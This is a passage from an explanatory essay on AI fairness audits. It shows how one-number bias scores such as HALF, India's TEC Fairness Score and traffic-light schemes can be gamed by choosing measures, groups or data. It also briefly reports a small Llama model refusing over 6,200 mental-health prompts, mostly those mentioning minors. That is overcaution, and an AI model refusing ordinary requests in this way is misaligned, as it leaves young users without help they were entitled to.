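A lender that doesn't make these choices in advance can keep its "bias: low" rating after almost any result by picking the measure that shows the least bias. Requiring every measure to be low would not help much, because hardly any realistic model could meet that requirement when base rates differ as much as they do in town three.

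### Turning several gaps into one score

An auditor who has measured several gaps can combine them into one score, but two models with the same score may harm different people. In the first two rows of the table below, the gaps are in approval rates among people who would repay. In the third row, a bank uses a language model for both mortgages and marketing. Each use gets a fairness score from 0 to 1, and the mortgage score counts three times as much as the marketing score.

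| Method | First model | Second model | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 20 points against group B, none against women | None against group B, 20 points against women | 20 points |
| Average gap | 12 points against group B, none against women | 6 points against group B, 6 against women | 6 points |
| Average weighted by severity | Mortgages 0.9, marketing 0.3 | Mortgages 0.7, marketing 0.9 | 0.75 |
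| Traffic light for equalized odds | Repayers in group B approved 18 points less often | Defaulters in group B approved 18 points more often | Green |

Using the largest gap prevents good results for one group from offsetting bad results for another. But a third model with 20-point gaps against both group B and women would also score 20, and its developer could close one of those gaps without improving the score. An average would fall after that fix, but it would also fall whenever the auditor added a comparison that showed no gap.

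Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal propose the traffic light in *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models Using Explainability Methods*. They average the gaps in true and false positive rates and propose green for any average below 10 points. A model with an 18-point gap in one rate and none in the other averages 9 points, so it would be green. The first model in that row turns away reliable borrowers, while the second lends to people who may end up with debts they cannot pay.

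In town three, the same scheme gives two colours for one pair of approval rates. The difference of 18 points is green because it is below 20. The ratio of 0.68 is amber or red, since green starts at 0.8 and the scheme sets no exact boundary between amber and red. Bhaumik and colleagues do report the lights separately, and they rate the accuracy of explanations apart from discrimination, so good explanations cannot get a model a green light for fairness.

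Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, weight results by severity to compare language models. They convert results on 12 datasets into scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fairer behaviour, and calculate

HALF = 100 × Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

Datasets on medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3. Those on education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and those on news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1.

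Two OpenAI models from 2025 had nearly equal overall scores, 58.5 for o4-mini and 57.9 for GPT-4.1-mini. On one mental health dataset, o4-mini scored 0.78 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.57, but in education o4-mini scored only 0.25 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.67. A school that chose by overall score would pick the model that did much worse in education. The ranking also depends on how the 12 scores are weighted, since GPT-4.1-mini leads by 56.6 to 55.5 in a plain average.

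Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and advise users to set their own. They also report that weighting changes the ranking of models substantially, but their unweighted totals do not match the scores they print. For Claude 4, they give an unweighted total of 76.3, but the 12 scores average about 61.

The HALF score also counts different kinds of problems as bias. One medical dataset tests whether misleading framing causes a model to make mistakes, which has nothing to do with groups. In a mental health test, a small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts, and the empty answers lowered its fairness score. The model tended to refuse when a prompt mentioned a minor or a teenager. That could put young people at a disadvantage, but it would need a different remedy from a biased judgement.

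### India's Fairness Score

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body, published a standard in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*, which reposted TEC's earlier call for ideas, describes the assessment as voluntary.

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe an existing standard that has three steps. The assessor first uses a questionnaire to sort the system into high, medium or low risk of bias, then chooses measures and thresholds, and finally tests the system and combines the results into a score that people can read "at a glance". A system can therefore be rated "low" risk before anyone has measured any gap between groups. The standard focuses on models trained on labelled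 tables, and the paper proposes extending it to images, text and language models.

The score comes from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. It has two stages:

Bias Index = √[ Σ (M − M′)² / n ]

Fairness Score = 1 − √[ Σ (Bias Index)² / m ]

M is the value of a fairness measure and M′ is its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. Each protected attribute has its own Bias Index, calculated from n measures, and the Fairness Score combines the indexes of all m attributes. A score of 0.9 or more counts as fair.

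The 2022 framework uses five measures. Two compare the groups' shares of favourable outcomes in the training data, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The other three use the model's results on test data. They are the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the gap between their false positive rates and the average of those two gaps.

Suppose the lender's training records have the same base rates as the applicants in town three, 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The difference is 0.3, and the ratio is 0.5, which is 0.5 below its ideal of 1. The other three measures are perfect. The Bias Index is √[(0.3² + 0.5²)/5] = 0.26, so the Fairness Score is 0.74 and the lender fails. Two changes in procedure give very different scores for the same model.

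| How the auditor applies the framework | Fairness Score |
|---|---|
| Group A counts as the privileged group | 0.74 |
| Group B counts as the privileged group | 0.53 |
| The lender withholds its training data | 1.00 |

Swapping the groups turns the ratio of 0.5 into 2, which is further from 1. If the lender withholds its training data, the auditor skips the first two measures and uses a nearly balanced test dataset. The lender gets a perfect score as long as its error rates on that dataset are still equal, but the certificate must mention the skipped checks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could manipulate the choice of privileged group, and suggest that the law could require developers to share training data.

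Averaging can also help a lender pass. In town one, the true positive rate is 20 points higher in group A and the false positive rate is 20 points lower, so the average of the two gaps is zero. The Fairness Score is 0.87, just short of fair. If the auditor also tested a second attribute and found no gaps, the score would rise to 0.91 and the lender would pass. Among applicants who would repay, it would still reject those in group B three times as often as those in group A.

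One of the 2022 paper's results has a similar problem. After the researchers balanced the German Credit data between the sexes, their model scored 0.91, which counts as fair. Yet among people who were bad credit risks, the model classified men as good risks 16.7 percentage points more often than women. The balancing had made the score's two training-data measures perfect by design, and without them the score would be 0.89. The test set was small, so part of the 16.7-point gap may be due to chance, but the score has no margin of error to show this.

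*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a tool that applies the TEC standard and adds 95% intervals. Its version of the Bias Index measures a model's distance from a "fair" baseline model, not from the ideal values. In a test on the COMPAS data, the baseline had a gap of 18.7 points in positive predictions, while a model designed to be biased by race had a gap of 10.6 points.

Prakash and colleagues' formula automatically gives the baseline a score of 1.00 and would give the race-biased model about 0.80. If scores were measured from the ideal values instead, the order would reverse, with the baseline at about 0.62 and the race-biased model at about 0.82. This comparison is uncertain because Prakash and colleagues do not make clear which groups the baseline's figures compare.

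### "Low risk of bias" in medical research

Medical researchers use almost the same words for a different judgement. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2019 checklist for assessing healthcare prediction models and the studies that report them. The updated checklist has separate parts for how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the checklist, lists 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation.

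According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, the evaluation part assesses the risk of bias in the model's estimated performance. A model might look too accurate if, for instance, a study tests it on unusual patients or analyses the results badly. The checklist covers four areas: participants and data, predictors, outcomes, and analysis. A study is rated low overall only if all four areas are rated low, so good analysis cannot compensate for badly chosen participants.

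A careful study of the lender could earn "low risk of bias" by following all 2,000 applicants in town three and correctly reporting that the model was right about 80% of them. The rating would mean that readers can trust the 80% figure, even if the two groups' approval rates were 56% and 38%. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* reports that the update adds criteria on algorithmic bias and the representativeness of data, so the checklist covers more than how researchers conducted a study. But a buyer who sees "low risk of bias" in a medical paper should not take it as a finding about group fairness.

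### What companies tested in their own audits

Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten bias self-audits published by language model developers (five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI). They found 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks. In 17 of the 23, the test assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer, or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech.

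Most people who encounter bias are not looking for it. A teacher might ask a model for a story about a star student who helps a struggling classmate. In one model's story, John was the star of his Spanish class and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, was struggling. A single story may be harmless, but a class that reads dozens of them will notice that the same kinds of students always need help. Shieh and Monroe-White argue that tools which score one text at a time for toxicity or sentiment don't detect this pattern, much as explanations of single decisions don't reveal the gap in town two.

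This criticism applies to some tests more than others. Anthropic also gave its models hypothetical decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job, and compared the rate of favourable answers between groups, which can reveal a pattern across many decisions. The review covers models from 2024 and earlier, so newer self-audits may be broader. Still, a developer could truthfully report low bias on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes without having tested how its model ranks job applicants.

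### Keeping the rating but adding conditions

Simple ratings are useful to both buyers and regulators. In proposing the Fairness Score, Agarwal and colleagues point out that many organisations buy AI systems off the shelf and lack the money or skills to test them. They compare a fairness certificate to the certificates that security auditors issue for websites. A regulator responsible for hundreds of systems needs a quick way to decide which to examine first.

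A short rating can meet that need if it includes its conditions, for example "bias low by equalized odds: groups A and B, cutoff 50, gaps under 10 points". A buyer can read this in a few seconds, and another auditor could check whether it is true. Whoever runs the scheme should choose the measure and the limit before seeing any results. The measure needs to be in the rating itself, because a salesperson is likely to leave out footnotes.

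The buyer should be able to look up a fuller statement. To write one for town three, the lender first has to find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it lends to 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, and 54 repay in group A and 20 in group B. It could then publish the following.

> The model has low bias by equalized odds but does not meet the four-fifths rule. The lender compared groups A and B, as reported by applicants, among all 2,000 people who applied in town three in 2024, using a cutoff of 50. It calls a gap low if the whole 95% interval is within 10 points, and it counts three missed payments within two years as a default. Among people who would repay, the model approves an estimated 80% of group A and 79% of group B, with an interval for the gap from 7 points in favour of group B to 8 points in favour of group A. Among people who would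 default, it approves about 20% of each group, and the interval for the gap extends less than 2 points either way. The lender estimated repayment among rejected applicants from a random sample of 200 in each group. The model approves 56% of all applicants in group A and 38% in group B, a ratio of 0.68. Of those approved, 86% in group A and 63% in group B repaid. The lender did not compare women and men, or combinations of sex and group. The results do not cover other towns, other cutoffs, or later applicants or versions of the model.

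With only 100 people from each group, the interval for the first gap would have reached about 12 points, so the lender could not have called the gap low. A lender unwilling to accept the 326 defaults in the larger sample could still publish the approval rates, but not the equalized-odds rating.

A statement that rests on explanations alone would be much cheaper.

> The lender calculated SHAP values for all 2,000 decisions. Every decision depended only on income and credit history, not on a protected attribute. Bias: low.

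The first two sentences are true, but they would also be true in town two, so they do not support the rating. The statement does not specify any groups, outcomes or gaps, so no audit result could contradict it. The lender could make the statement accurate by replacing the rating with "The model does not use protected attributes as inputs."
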